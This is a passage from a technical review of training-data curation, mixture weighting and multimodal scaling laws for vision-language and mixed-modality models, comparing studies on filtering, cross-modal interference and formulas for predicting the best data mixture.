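An experiment that seems to compare filtering with no filtering often compares two mixtures as well. A developer who scores every example in a pool and keeps those above one threshold will keep more of some datasets than of others. If dataset i has weight hᵢ before filtering and the filter keeps a fraction rᵢ of it, then under proportional sampling its new weight is

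hᵢ′ = hᵢrᵢ / (h₁r₁ + h₂r₂ + … + hₖrₖ).

The denominator is the fraction of the whole pool that survives. Here is an invented example with three data types:

| | Captions | Instruction data | Text-only data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before filtering | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Fraction kept | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Weight after filtering | 26% | 47% | 26% |

The filter has nearly halved the weight of captions and raised the weight of instruction data by more than half. If the model improves, the developer may credit the removal of bad examples, although a random sample with the new proportions might have improved it just as much.

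Filtering by image-text similarity suits captions, because a caption describes its picture. But the answer to a question about a chart may be "14%", which describes almost nothing about how the chart looks, so the same filter would probably remove a lot of good instruction data. A developer could then conclude that filtering doesn't help, when the problem was the loss of instruction data.

One more training run separates the two effects. The developer trains a model on randomly chosen examples in the post-filter proportions, which are 26%, 47% and 26% in the example. The difference between this model and the unfiltered one is the effect of composition, and the difference between it and the filtered one is the effect of choosing better examples. Another method is to filter within each dataset and keep the weights fixed. When data is scarce, this makes the filter look worse than it is, because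 if a dataset loses 80% of its examples but keeps its weight, the remaining examples repeat five times as often.

Choosing a mixture can also work as a crude filter. Moving weight from web captions to instruction data replaces text of uneven quality with text that people or models wrote for training, and a weight of zero removes a dataset. So the finding of Farina and colleagues doesn't mean that quality is unimportant. In a pool of existing datasets, usefulness may vary more between datasets, which weights can account for, than between examples in the same dataset.

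### DatologyAI's curation study

The strongest result for curation as a whole comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in reporting a large effect. Its paper *20/20 Vision Language Models* changed only the data and kept the architecture, training settings and number of training tokens fixed.

They began with MAmmoTH-VL, a collection of open instruction datasets whose annotations its makers had partly rewritten with AI models into longer, step-by-step answers. Keeping only examples with a single image left about 10 million. The team trained one set of models on this collection as it stood and another on a curated version, with 25 billion tokens each. They did four things to the data:

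- removed duplicates, which were common because the source datasets overlap
- adjusted the mixture for coverage and balance
- filtered out examples with little useful content, broken examples and examples unlike the rest, while trying to keep rare but useful ones
- added synthetic data, some of it general and some written for particular skills

The average score across 20 public benchmarks rose by 13.0 points for a 1-billion-parameter model, 11.7 points (from 53.8 to 65.5) for a 2-billion-parameter model, and 14.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model. Both versions of the data went through the same check for leaked test questions, which removed 0.19% of documents, so differences in leak filtering don't explain the gains.

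The team published no run that adds or removes one of the four steps, so the 11.7 points can't be divided among them. Grouping the benchmark scores by skill gives some indirect evidence, since a few benchmarks account for most of the gain. The table also includes a second experiment that raised the context length, the maximum number of tokens in one training sequence, from about 4,000 to about 16,000.

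| Benchmarks (2-billion-parameter model) | Number | Average gain, 4,000-token context | Average gain, 16,000-token context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding or pointing to a described object | 4 | 33.9 | 47.1 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 3 | 17.2 | 12.9 |
| All others (documents, charts, captions, maths and so on) | 13 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| All | 20 | 11.7 | 11.9 |

Seven of the twenty benchmarks supply about 80% of the total gain at the shorter context length and 95% at the longer one. The average gain persists at every context length, as the DatologyAI team says, but most of the gain on the other thirteen benchmarks disappears at the longer one.

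The uncurated models were also weakest and least stable at finding objects. On RefCOCO, the uncurated 2-billion-parameter model averaged 44.3 with a standard deviation of 11.5 across three training runs that differed only in the random seed, while the curated one averaged 85.1 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The uncurated 4-billion-parameter model scored 33.2, so greater size didn't help. The uncurated models' weakness at finding objects partly explains why the curated 1-billion-parameter model beat the uncurated 4-billion-parameter one on the full set of benchmarks, 61.9 to 54.7.

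Curation improved the model's ability to find objects under every scoring rule the team tried. Averaged over three RefCOCO tests, the centre of the predicted box fell inside the correct region 70% of the time before curation and 91% after. Under a much stricter rule, which requires the predicted and correct boxes to overlap by at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy rose from 15% to 70%. The model trained on uncurated data could often tell roughly where the object was but drew the box badly.

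That pattern looks more like a shortage of the right training examples than an excess of bad ones. The team says the object-finding benchmarks were among the 11 that guided its synthetic data or its choice of mixture. Without an ablation I can only guess, but the most natural explanation is that new examples and a larger share of the mixture for this skill produced most of the gain there, while deduplication and filtering contributed more to the smaller gains elsewhere.

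Scores on the nine benchmarks that did not guide the curation rose by 7.2 points on average, which is good evidence that the team did more than tune to its tests. The three spatial benchmarks account for about four fifths of that gain too, and scores on the other six rose by 2.3 points on average. One of the six, BLINK, which has questions about several images at once, improved by 3.1 points even though the training data had only single images.

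### Why both results can be right

The two studies started with different data and measured against different baselines, which may be why they seem to disagree about how much cleaning data helps.

| | Farina and colleagues | *20/20 Vision Language Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | 160 datasets, 6 trillion tokens, four data types | About 10 million single-image instruction examples |
| Reference | FineVision, already cleaned | The starting pool, uncurated |
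| What differs from the reference | Source datasets and mixture | Duplicates, mixture, filtering and synthetic data |
| Gain with 2 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens | 1.1 points on 33 tasks | 11.7 points on 20 benchmarks |
| Gain for the largest model | 5.4 points (8 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens) | 14.0 points (4 billion parameters, 25 billion tokens) |

The 2-billion-parameter row is the closest to a like-for-like comparison, though the benchmarks, encoders and language models still differ. Most of the gap between 1.1 and 11.7 probably comes from the different baselines. DatologyAI's lead would likely have been smaller if it had compared its curated data with FineVision.

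A filter can only remove faults that are still in the data. DataComp's pools came straight from the web, where many captions have nothing to do with their images, and filtering gave large gains. The DataComp-VLM pool consists of open datasets and material from earlier research, many of which had already been filtered, so a second filter has fewer bad examples to remove. MAmmoTH-VL lies in between. Its examples came from existing instruction datasets, but combining them had left many duplicated images and questions, and some skills were poorly covered.

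The two teams also mean different things by "mixture". Farina and colleagues vary the shares of four data types. DatologyAI's pool is all instruction data, so its team could only adjust the balance within that type, for example between charts, documents and object-finding. Raising the share of object-finding examples would count as mixing and would fit the view that composition matters most. But writing new examples is neither filtering nor mixing in the strict sense, because no choice of weights can give a model data that the pool doesn't contain.

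## Do text, images and audio help or hinder one another in joint training?

Giving image data a larger weight leaves fewer tokens for text. It can also change how much the model learns from each remaining text token, through transfer and capacity competition. Transfer is the effect that data of one modality has on the loss for another. It is positive when the loss falls, for example because a model trained on text about bridges can more easily predict a caption about one. When the loss rises, researchers call it interference. Capacity competition arises because all modalities share a fixed number of parameters, so parameters that fit sounds or pictures are less available for words.

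The measured effect of joint training depends on the comparison. A team can keep the number of text tokens fixed and add images, or keep the total number of tokens fixed and replace some text with images. Performance on text nearly always looks worse in the second case because the model has seen less text. To separate this effect from transfer and competition, researchers start from a formula for the loss on a single kind of data.

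### The ordinary scaling law

The standard formula, which comes from work on text-only models, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the other five numbers to the results of many training runs. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nothing can predict the next word with certainty. The middle term is the extra loss from the model being finite, and the last term is the extra loss from the data being finite.

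Khandelwal and colleagues fitted the law to text, images and audio:

| | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.91 | 5.67 | 4.36 |
| α (model size) | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| β (tokens) | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

With these exponents, doubling the tokens cuts the data term by 21% for text and by 30% for images and audio. The exponents also determine the best balance between parameters (N) and tokens (D) for a given amount of compute, which is roughly proportional to N × D. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so the best N is proportional to compute raised to the power β/(α + β). With ten times the compute, the best split is about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens for text or images, and about 4.2 times the parameters and 2.4 times the tokens for audio.

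The formula leaves out anything the model learned from other data. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) used one recipe to train vision-language models from several families of pretrained language models. The formula fitted well within the Falcon3 family, from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters. It failed when the comparison included Llama-3.2-3B, which is almost the same size as the 3-billion-parameter Falcon3 model but had different text pretraining. The multimodal losses of these two models followed different curves, but a formula with only N and D predicts nearly the same curve for both.

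### The first law with an interaction term

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, added a term for the interaction between two modalities. They ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, code, images, speech and molecules, and then trained models on seven of the possible pairs. If Lᵢ and Lⱼ are the ordinary laws for the two kinds of data alone, the loss of a model trained on both is

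L = ½(Lᵢ + Lⱼ) − C + A′/N^a + B′/(Dᵢ + Dⱼ)^b,

with separate values of C, A′, B′, a and b for each pair. C is the most the pair can gain from information they share. The last two terms are the cost of competition, which shrinks as the model and the data grow. If C is larger than that cost, the joint model beats the average of two separate models trained on the same number of tokens of each kind, and the pair is synergistic. If C is smaller, the two kinds of data are in competition. The point where they are equal is the "competition barrier".

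Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted the law to models of at most 6.7 billion parameters. For speech and text, it predicted that crossing the barrier with the least compute would take 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 50 billion tokens, and it crossed the barrier.

Competition between modalities was also visible during training. In one 2.7-billion-parameter run on speech and text, the speech loss stopped improving for about 15,000 steps while the average loss across both kept falling. Such pauses were rarer in larger models, as expected if the modalities were competing for parameters.

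The experiments behind this law mixed every pair of modalities half and half, so they can't show what happens to a modality with 10% of the tokens. The law also predicts one averaged loss, so a pair could look neutral even if one modality gained and the other lost.

### Effective parameters

Khandelwal and colleagues fill both gaps with a separate law for each modality that works for any mixture. They fitted it to 268 training runs on text, images and audio, alone and in combination, with models of 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters and up to 150 billion tokens per run. The models are mixtures of experts with 16 expert sub-networks in each layer. A routing step sends each token to two of them, and all tokens also use one shared expert.

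The law keeps the ordinary form but replaces N and D with "effective" values. For a modality with weight h, the effective number of parameters is

N_eff = N × exp(c(1 − h)),

where 1 − h is the share of all the other data and c is a fitted number. With c below zero, other data reduces the capacity available to the modality. All three fitted values are negative:

| | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
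| c | −0.46 | −0.85 | −1.87 |
| Effective parameters at a 50% share | 0.79N | 0.65N | 0.39N |
| Effective parameters at a 10% share | 0.66N | 0.47N | 0.19N |
| Increase in the model-size term at a 10% share | 15% | about 50% | about 70% |

When audio makes up a tenth of the mixture, the size-related part of its loss is the same as in an audio-only model with about a fifth as many parameters. Audio trained alone also gains more from a larger model than from more tokens, so both results are reasons to use audio's compute for more parameters.

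According to the routing records, text and image tokens in the largest models went to the same experts in nearly the same proportions, with a difference of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The modalities therefore seem to compete inside experts that they all share.

### Effective data and repetition

The effective number of tokens depends on repetition and on transfer. If a modality has U unique tokens and a repetition ratio r,

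D_eff = U × φ(r) × exp(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂),

where h₁ and h₂ are the weights of the other two modalities, and v₁ and v₂ measure how much each helps or hurts. The repetition function is

φ(r) = 1 + R(1 − exp(−(r − 1)/R)).

The first pass counts in full, since φ(1) = 1. R is the most that repetition can ever add, measured in passes over fresh data. It is 1.00 for images and 1.76 for audio, so no amount of repetition makes an image dataset worth more than about two fresh ones. The value of each pass, as a share of a fresh pass, works out as follows:

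| Pass | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 63% | 76% |
| Third | 23% | 43% |
| Fourth | 9% | 24% |
| Fifth | 3% | 14% |

Earlier work had found that text could repeat up to four times with little loss. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that part of the difference may come from their use of mixture-of-experts models, which overfit repeated text faster than ordinary networks do. The penalty for repetition also grew with model size. Their smallest models did almost as well on 5 billion image tokens seen twice as on 10 billion seen once. The function has no term for model size, so it may overestimate the penalty for small models and underestimate it for large ones.

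The transfer numbers are uneven:

| Effect of | On text | On images | On audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | −0.58 | −0.10 |
| Images | −0.56 | – | −0.80 |
| Audio | +0.15 | +0.13 | – |

Suppose a model trains on 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, which gives images a weight of 9.1%. The text then counts as 1 trillion × exp(−0.558 × 0.091), or about 950 billion tokens. Interference thus cancels about 50 billion text tokens, which raises the data term of the text loss by less than 2%. Interference affects the images much more because text makes up 91% of the mixture, and the 100 billion image tokens count as only about 59 billion.

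Audio's two small positive effects are probably noise, because the estimates varied by more than their average when Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the law with one model size left out at a time. Of the three modalities, images hinder the others most, especially audio.

### How well the law predicts

Khandelwal and colleagues tested the law on three runs that they had not used to fit it. One trained a larger model, with 12.6 billion parameters, from scratch. The other two continued training an 8.3-billion-parameter model that had already seen 100 billion text tokens. The errors below are for predicted loss relative to observed loss.

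| Run | Text | Images | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch: 185 billion text, 7.5 billion image, 7.5 billion audio tokens | +2.5% | −0.1% | −2.1% |
| Continued: 10 billion text, 20 billion image, 20 billion audio | −6.7% | +0.1% | −0.1% |
| Continued: 40 billion text, 5 billion image, 5 billion audio | −1.0% | +1.7% | −0.1% |

The law's one large miss came when images and audio suddenly filled 80% of the mixture. Text loss jumped, and 10 billion text tokens weren't enough to bring it back down. The law can't represent this kind of forgetting because it adds up all the text tokens a model has seen and ignores their order.

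The other errors look small partly because most of the loss is E, which no mixture can change. An error of about 2% of the total loss is roughly an eighth of the loss that training can still reduce. An error of that size could easily hide a small difference between two candidate mixtures.

The transfer terms are also the least certain part of the law. When the law was refitted without the repetition function, the typical error rose by 49%, and without effective parameters it rose by 38%, but without transfer it barely changed. Khandelwal and colleagues also ran four tests in which they fitted the law to smaller models and predicted the results of the largest. In two of them, the version without transfer had the smaller worst error. Capacity competition and transfer both grow with the share of other data, so the fit can probably attribute some of one's effect to the other. When the law was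 fitted to only the two smallest model sizes, the estimated effect of images on text was −0.04 instead of −0.56. The 50 billion cancelled text tokens are therefore a rough estimate, for a run at least five times longer than any in the experiment.

Khandelwal and colleagues present the law as a framework for other teams to refit to their own models, since its numbers probably depend on the tokenizers, training objective, expert design and data quality. They leave tests well beyond 10 billion active parameters or 1 trillion tokens to future work.

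### Image understanding and image generation

The claim that text and images interfere depends on what "image loss" means. Half of the image data in these runs put the picture before the caption, so the model predicted words from an image, while the other half reversed the order, so the model predicted image tokens from words. The image loss combined both kinds of prediction.

When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the image law separately for each task, the effect of text was +0.400 on image understanding and −0.716 on image generation. In the mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the image tokens would be worth about 144 billion for understanding and 52 billion for generation. The combined figure of −0.58 is close to the generation value, probably because a picture has many more tokens than its caption and so dominates the average. The per-task values appear in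 a footnote, without the stability checks that the team ran on the main numbers.

The difference in sign makes sense because captions are ordinary language, so a model trained on a lot of text has already learned most of what it needs to write them. Learning English helps much less with predicting the next image token.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NaViL*, found that language pretraining strongly helped captioning in a different setting. They trained models on web images and captions, starting either from a pretrained language model or from scratch. The model trained from scratch needed more than ten times as much data to reach a comparable caption loss, and still wrote worse captions.

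A more recent paper, *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026), seems to contradict this. It pretrained small language models on text, joined them to a vision encoder and continued training on captions. It estimates that a text token lowers the caption loss only as much as 0.013 caption tokens, so text pretraining helped very little. But the experiments on training order used at most about 30 billion text tokens, equivalent at that rate to 0.4 billion caption tokens. A trillion text tokens would be equivalent to 13 billion. The two findings are compatible if the language model in the NaViL experiment was trained on far more text, as full-size language models usually are.

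### When the loss counts only text

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about text in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion text tokens plus 0, 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens. They fed in images as continuous vectors and computed the loss only on text tokens.

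The team found the lowest text loss that any of its models reached for each amount of compute spent on text tokens, and fitted a curve to these points for each ratio. From the curves it estimated how much compute each mixture needs to match the text loss of a text-only run. If the text-only run costs 100 units, the results are:

| Multimodal-to-text ratio | Compute on text | Compute on multimodal data | Total |
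|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 95.2 | 9.5 | 104.7 |
| 0.2 | 91.5 | 18.3 | 109.8 |
| 0.3 | 89.9 | 27.0 | 116.9 |

Matching the text-only model takes 4.7%, 9.8% and 16.9% more total compute, but less compute goes to text because the multimodal data replaces some of the text. Each unit of compute used on multimodal data saves about 0.5 units of text compute at the lowest ratio and 0.37 at the highest. Liew and colleagues found similar exchange rates for the text loss. In their fits, a caption token is worth 0.44 of a text token and a token from an interleaved document is worth 0.77, before a separate penalty for competition.

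The rule compares the best model size for each mixture, so a developer who adds images while keeping the model size fixed may not recover the text loss. It also assumes that the curves for all four ratios have the same shape and differ only in scale.

Adding images barely changed scores on text benchmarks. Every run used 250 billion text tokens. As the ratio of image to text data rose from 0 to 0.3, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 44.8, 45.5, 45.2 and 46.0 on 16 text benchmarks. The 874-million-parameter models averaged 37.3, 36.9, 37.7 and 36.7, so the small gain at the largest size doesn't look like a trend. The models with images also had up to 30% more total training.

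Spatial reasoning improved more clearly. SpatialEval includes questions about mazes and maps described only in words, and the largest model scored 41.4 at a ratio of 0.3 and 36.0 with no images. Wu and colleagues report that the gap widens with model size, but in the scores listed with the other text benchmarks, the gain was 9 points at 590 million parameters, under half a point at 874 million and 5.5 points at 3 billion. The largest text-only model reached 40.3 during training before falling to 36.0, so part of the final gap may be chance.

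In a follow-up, *More Than Seeing*, the same group (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the images from that of the text around them. They trained two models at each size on the same text in the same order. One received the images, and the other received a blank filler vector in place of every image patch. The loss on ordinary text differed by 0.13% at most and by 0.006% on average, so the images had no measurable effect on the prediction of ordinary text. The text compute savings in the table above probably come from the extra text in the multimodal data's captions and web documents.

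Images helped the model predict the words in image-text examples, and this benefit grew with scale. Without images, the loss on those words was 3.4% higher at the smallest compute budget and 8.1% higher at the largest. Some spatial skills also carried over to questions with no image. In the largest model, images gave the most consistent gains in locating things, navigation and planning, and less consistent gains in geometry and everyday physics.

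### Why the two 2026 studies differ

Under the law of Khandelwal and colleagues, each text token in a mixture that is about 9% images is worth about 5% less than in text-only training. Wu's group estimates that, with a similar share of multimodal data, the compute spent on text is worth about 5% more. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Khandelwal and colleagues | Wu and colleagues, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* |
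|---|---|---|
| Form of images | Tokens from a fixed vocabulary | Continuous patch vectors |
| Tokens that count in the loss | Text, image and audio | Text only |
| Multimodal data | Image-caption pairs in both orders; speech | Image-text pairs and interleaved documents |
| Multimodal share when mixed with text | 5% to 50% | 9% to 23% |
| Main evidence on text | Validation loss | Training loss and 16 benchmarks |

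The training objective is probably the most important difference. A model that has to predict image tokens must use parameters to represent how pictures look, and every image adds gradients to the parameters that text uses. If images are only context, the model needs to extract just enough from them to predict the words. The opposite signs for image understanding and image generation also suggest that the objective matters. The long prose passages in interleaved documents may also have helped text in Wu's experiments. Neither team trained the same models with and without a loss on image tokens, which would show how much the objective matters.

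The papers seem to disagree more than they do partly because they report different quantities. Khandelwal and colleagues express harm as lost tokens, so losing 50 billion tokens sounds serious even though it barely changes the text loss. Wu's group emphasises that the extra compute is smaller than the amount a developer adds along with the images. Both results imply that a text-heavy mixture with 10% images harms text performance very little.

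### Reducing competition

How much modalities compete also depends on the network's architecture. Tian and colleagues gave image and text tokens separate attention and feed-forward weights in each layer, but still let the two kinds of token attend to each other. This model needed a tenth of the data to match an ordinary network's validation loss. It had more parameters in total, but no more were active for each token. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) also favours separate feed-forward layers, but it recommends sharing attention. Tian and colleagues had tried separating only the feed-forward layers and found that image and text features developed very different scales.

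The order in which a model sees text and captions also affects how well it learns each. Liew and colleagues gave every model the same text and caption tokens but varied how much text came first. Mixing captions in from the start gave the best text loss, and saving all of them for the end gave the best caption loss. In the 300-million-parameter model, saving them lowered the caption loss from 1.15 to 0.99 but raised the text loss from 3.41 to 6.31, because the last stage contained no text. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the reduction in caption loss was smaller, at 0.10 instead of 0.16, while the increase in text loss was about the same.

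The lower caption loss didn't lead to better answers about pictures. On MME, a test of image understanding, the 300-million-parameter models scored 67.0% with captions throughout and 67.7% with captions last. At 1 billion parameters, captions throughout did better, scoring 70.6% against 68.4%. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* also finds early joint training more effective, and reports that models given images late tend to rely on what they learned from language instead of on the picture.

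## Can a formula predict the best mixture?

A formula that predicts the loss for any mixture lets a developer compare thousands of mixtures by calculation and then do one large training run. Shukor and colleagues built such a formula for text, captions and interleaved documents. They fitted it on models with under 1 billion parameters, and it predicted the losses of models with up to 8 billion to within about 1%. The mixtures it chose beat uniform mixtures, random mixtures and earlier recipes.

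### The additive law and the joint law

Shukor and colleagues assume that, for any one mixture, the loss L on a target dataset follows the ordinary scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. The target dataset may or may not be one of the training datasets. They then need to find out how the law's five fitted numbers (E, A, B, α and β) change with the mixture.

Their additive law lets only E change:

L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + C₂h₂^γ₂ + … + Cₖhₖ^γₖ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

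Cᵢ measures how much dataset i helps with the target, and γᵢ controls how that help grows with the dataset's weight. When γᵢ is below 1, each extra percentage point of weight helps less than the one before. The sum is in the denominator, so a larger sum gives a lower loss.

N and D appear only in terms that don't contain h, so they add the same amount to the loss of every mixture. The law therefore predicts that the best mixture for a 100-million-parameter model is also best for an 8-billion-parameter one, and that a poor mixture raises the loss by the same amount at every scale. As Chen and colleagues point out, this means the law assumes that mixtures rank the same at every scale, which reusing a proxy model's best mixture also relies on.

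The joint law keeps the same mixture term but also lets the mixture change the model-size and data terms:

L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + Cₖhₖ^γₖ) + A(h)/N^α + B(h)/D^β

A(h) = (a₁h₁ + … + aₖhₖ)^p and B(h) = (b₁h₁ + … + bₖhₖ)^q

Under the joint law, a mixture with a high A(h) hurts small models a lot and large ones very little. The best mixture balances three terms, two of which shrink as N and D grow, so it changes with N and D. If all the a's are equal and all the b's are equal, A(h) and B(h) are constant because the weights sum to 1, and the joint law reduces to the additive one.

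The joint law's extra flexibility requires more data. With k datasets, the additive law has 5 + 2k numbers to fit for each target, and the joint law has 5 + 4k. For three datasets, that is 11 and 17.

### A two-dataset example

Suppose C₁ = 4, C₂ = 2 and both γ's are 0.5. The mixture term is 1/(4√h₁ + 2√h₂), and the best mixture makes 4√h₁ + 2√h₂ as large as possible. At that point, moving a little weight from one dataset to the other gains nothing, so 4√h₁ and 2√h₂ have equal slopes, 2/√h₁ = 1/√h₂. This gives h₁ = 4h₂, so the best mixture is 80% the first dataset and 20% the second.

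| Mixture (dataset 1 / dataset 2) | Mixture term | Excess over the best |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.236 | 0.012 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.229 | 0.006 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.225 | 0.002 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.224 | 0 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.226 | 0.002 |
| 100 / 0 | 0.250 | 0.026 |

The loss is nearly flat around the optimum. If the total loss is 2.5, going from 80/20 to 50/50 raises it by about 0.5%, and any mixture from 70/30 to 90/10 is within 0.1% of the lowest loss. Dropping dataset 2 raises the loss more than twice as much as moving to 50/50. A developer therefore doesn't need the exact optimum, and two formulas can recommend quite different weights that lead to almost equally good models.

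To illustrate the joint law with the same datasets, suppose dataset 1 is harder for small models, so that at some small size A(h)/N^α equals 0.10h₁ + 0.04h₂. The best mixture for that model is about 57/43. With α = 0.5, this term is a quarter as large for a model 16 times the size, and the best mixture is about 75/25. Even so, training the small model on the 80/20 mixture from the additive law would raise its loss by less than 0.007.

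### Fitting the laws on small models

For the multimodal experiment, Shukor and colleagues mixed text-only data from the DCLM web corpus, interleaved documents from Obelics, and captions from two web collections and a private one. They trained native multimodal models of 106 million, 275 million, 616 million and 932 million parameters on 20 to 100 billion tokens. They used 30 to 34 mixtures at each size, 127 in all, spaced evenly across the possible weightings in which every weight is at least 10%. The targets were held-out samples of the three data types, and each target had its own law.

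A constant learning rate reduced the number of training runs the experiment needed. Most developers lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so a half-finished run is a poor guide to what a shorter run would have achieved. With a constant rate, each intermediate checkpoint counts as a completed shorter run, which gave the team more than 1,000 data points to fit for the interleaved target. They checked this approach on text-only models trained with the usual declining rate. The laws predicted the performance of larger models just as well, and the additive law's best weights for four datasets changed by at most 2 percentage points.

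The team fitted the laws by minimising the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. A formula with this many unknowns has many solutions that no small change can improve, so the team used basin-hopping, which repeats a local search after random jumps and keeps the best result.

They then trained models of 2.3 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 to 160 billion tokens, with mixtures the fit had not included. The average errors, relative to the observed loss, were:

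| Target | 2.3 billion, additive | 2.3 billion, joint | 8 billion, additive | 8 billion, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.40% | 0.39% | 0.51% | 0.32% |
| Captions | 0.83% | 0.85% | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| Interleaved documents | 0.44% | 0.41% | 0.58% | 0.45% |

These errors are about as large as the difference between the 80/20 and 50/50 mixtures in the example, but they are less damaging than their size suggests. Only errors that differ between mixtures can change which one looks best, and an average error doesn't show how much of the error differs and how much is the same for every mixture.

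The laws were less accurate in other settings. In text-only models, the additive law's error ranged from 0.31% on a general web corpus to 4.45% on Wikipedia. For vision encoders trained on four kinds of image-caption data, both laws' predictions of the loss on synthetic captions were off by about 6%.

More complicated formulas didn't help much with multimodal data. A version in which the mixture also changes α and β had an average error of 0.60%, compared with 0.58% for the joint law and 0.62% for the additive law.

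The team could have used far fewer mixtures. Accuracy stopped improving at about 10 mixtures for three data types, and at about 20 for six or eight text datasets. Each mixture needs a run at several model sizes, so 10 mixtures at four sizes means about 40 runs. With very few mixtures, the additive law predicted slightly better than the joint law because it has fewer numbers to fit.

The team estimates that the multimodal fitting runs took 3.7 × 10²² arithmetic operations, almost five times as many as training one 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens. Fitting on only ten mixtures would have taken about as much computation as one and a half such training runs. The method therefore saves computation mainly when the final run is much larger than any run in this experiment.

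### Searching the simplex

Once they have a law, Shukor and colleagues find its minimum by mirror descent. The algorithm starts from some mixture and calculates how fast the predicted loss would change with each weight. It multiplies each weight by exp(−η × that rate), where η is a step size, then divides all the weights by their sum, so they stay positive and add up to 1. In the two-dataset example, with η = 5, one step goes from 50/50 to about 60/40 and the next to about 66/34, and the steps shrink as the mixture approaches 80/20.

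A developer usually wants a model that is good at several things. The algorithm can minimise the sum of the laws for each target, with extra weight on the more important targets. For a single target that is also a training dataset, the predicted best mixture usually consisted almost entirely of that dataset.

For the multimodal models, the team minimised the average loss over text, captions and interleaved documents for a budget of 100 billion tokens. They trained models of each size on the predicted mixtures and compared them with models trained on a uniform mixture, randomly chosen mixtures, and the recipes of two earlier Apple projects, including MM1. The predicted mixtures consistently gave a lower average loss, up to the largest models. The additive law's single mixture did about as well as the joint law's separate mixture for each size, as expected if the optimum is flat. The team calls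 the additive law the more practical of the two.

The text-only experiment gives a better idea of how much a mixture can matter. SlimPajama, a public text collection, has seven datasets, and Common Crawl web pages make up 52% of it. The mixture that the additive law predicted would minimise the average loss over the seven had 12% Common Crawl, 18% Stack Exchange (up from 3%) and 17% Wikipedia (up from 4%). A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 150 billion tokens of this mixture scored 32 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 25 for the original mixture and 30 for a uniform one. However, the original mixture did best on the harder of two school-science tests, by 43 to 40.

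According to the joint law, the best multimodal mixture gives less weight to interleaved documents as the token budget rises and more weight to text as the model gets larger. When the budget and model size grow together, the best mixture approaches a fixed point, and it makes little difference whether they grow in proportion or one grows as the square root of the other. This happens because the terms containing A(h) and B(h) shrink towards zero, leaving only the mixture term. If either the budget or the model size stays constant, its term doesn't shrink and the mixture settles elsewhere. These shifts are predictions of the fitted law. The two laws gave similar results, which suggests that adjusting the mixture to follow the shifts gains little at this scale.

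### Earlier laws for text

Two groups had published mixture laws for text-only models in 2024. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed an exponential formula for the loss on dataset i:

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁h₁ + tᵢ₂h₂ + … + tᵢₖhₖ)

A negative tᵢⱼ means that training on dataset j lowers the loss on dataset i. The formula doesn't include model size or token budget, so it holds only for one combination of the two. To predict the best mixture at a larger scale, Ye and colleagues first use ordinary scaling laws to predict the loss of each trial mixture at that scale, then fit the exponential formula to those predictions. They trained models of 70 million to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures for 30 billion tokens, and used the results to predict the best mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. The model trained on the predicted mixture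 matched the default mixture's final loss in 73% of the training steps. They estimated that the default mixture would have needed 48% more training to match the predicted mixture's final result. Errors can accumulate across the nested fits, and the predicted losses were lower than the real ones.

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, used a simpler formula with only a dataset's own weight and the number of training steps, s:

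Lᵢ = (Aᵢ/hᵢ^αᵢ) × (Bᵢ/s^βᵢ + Cᵢ)

The formula needs only five fitted numbers per dataset. Ge and colleagues report an average error below 0.2%, but the test was easy because they predicted the last of 20 checkpoints from earlier points that included the other 19 from the same run. The formula also assumes that the loss on a dataset doesn't depend on which other datasets fill the rest of the mixture. That is doubtful for multimodal data, since Khandelwal and colleagues found that images hinder audio far more than text does. The formula also predicts an infinite loss on any dataset with a weight of zero, although a model trained without code can still predict some code.

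Shukor and colleagues compared all three formulas on a 200-million-parameter text model, fitting them to 25 mixtures and testing them on 59 others. On the four datasets, the exponential formula had an error of 0.21% to 0.44%, and the additive law had an error of 0.12% to 0.19%. In a similar test that also varied the number of tokens, BiMix had an error of 0.54% to 2.26%, compared with 0.15% to 0.26% for the additive law.

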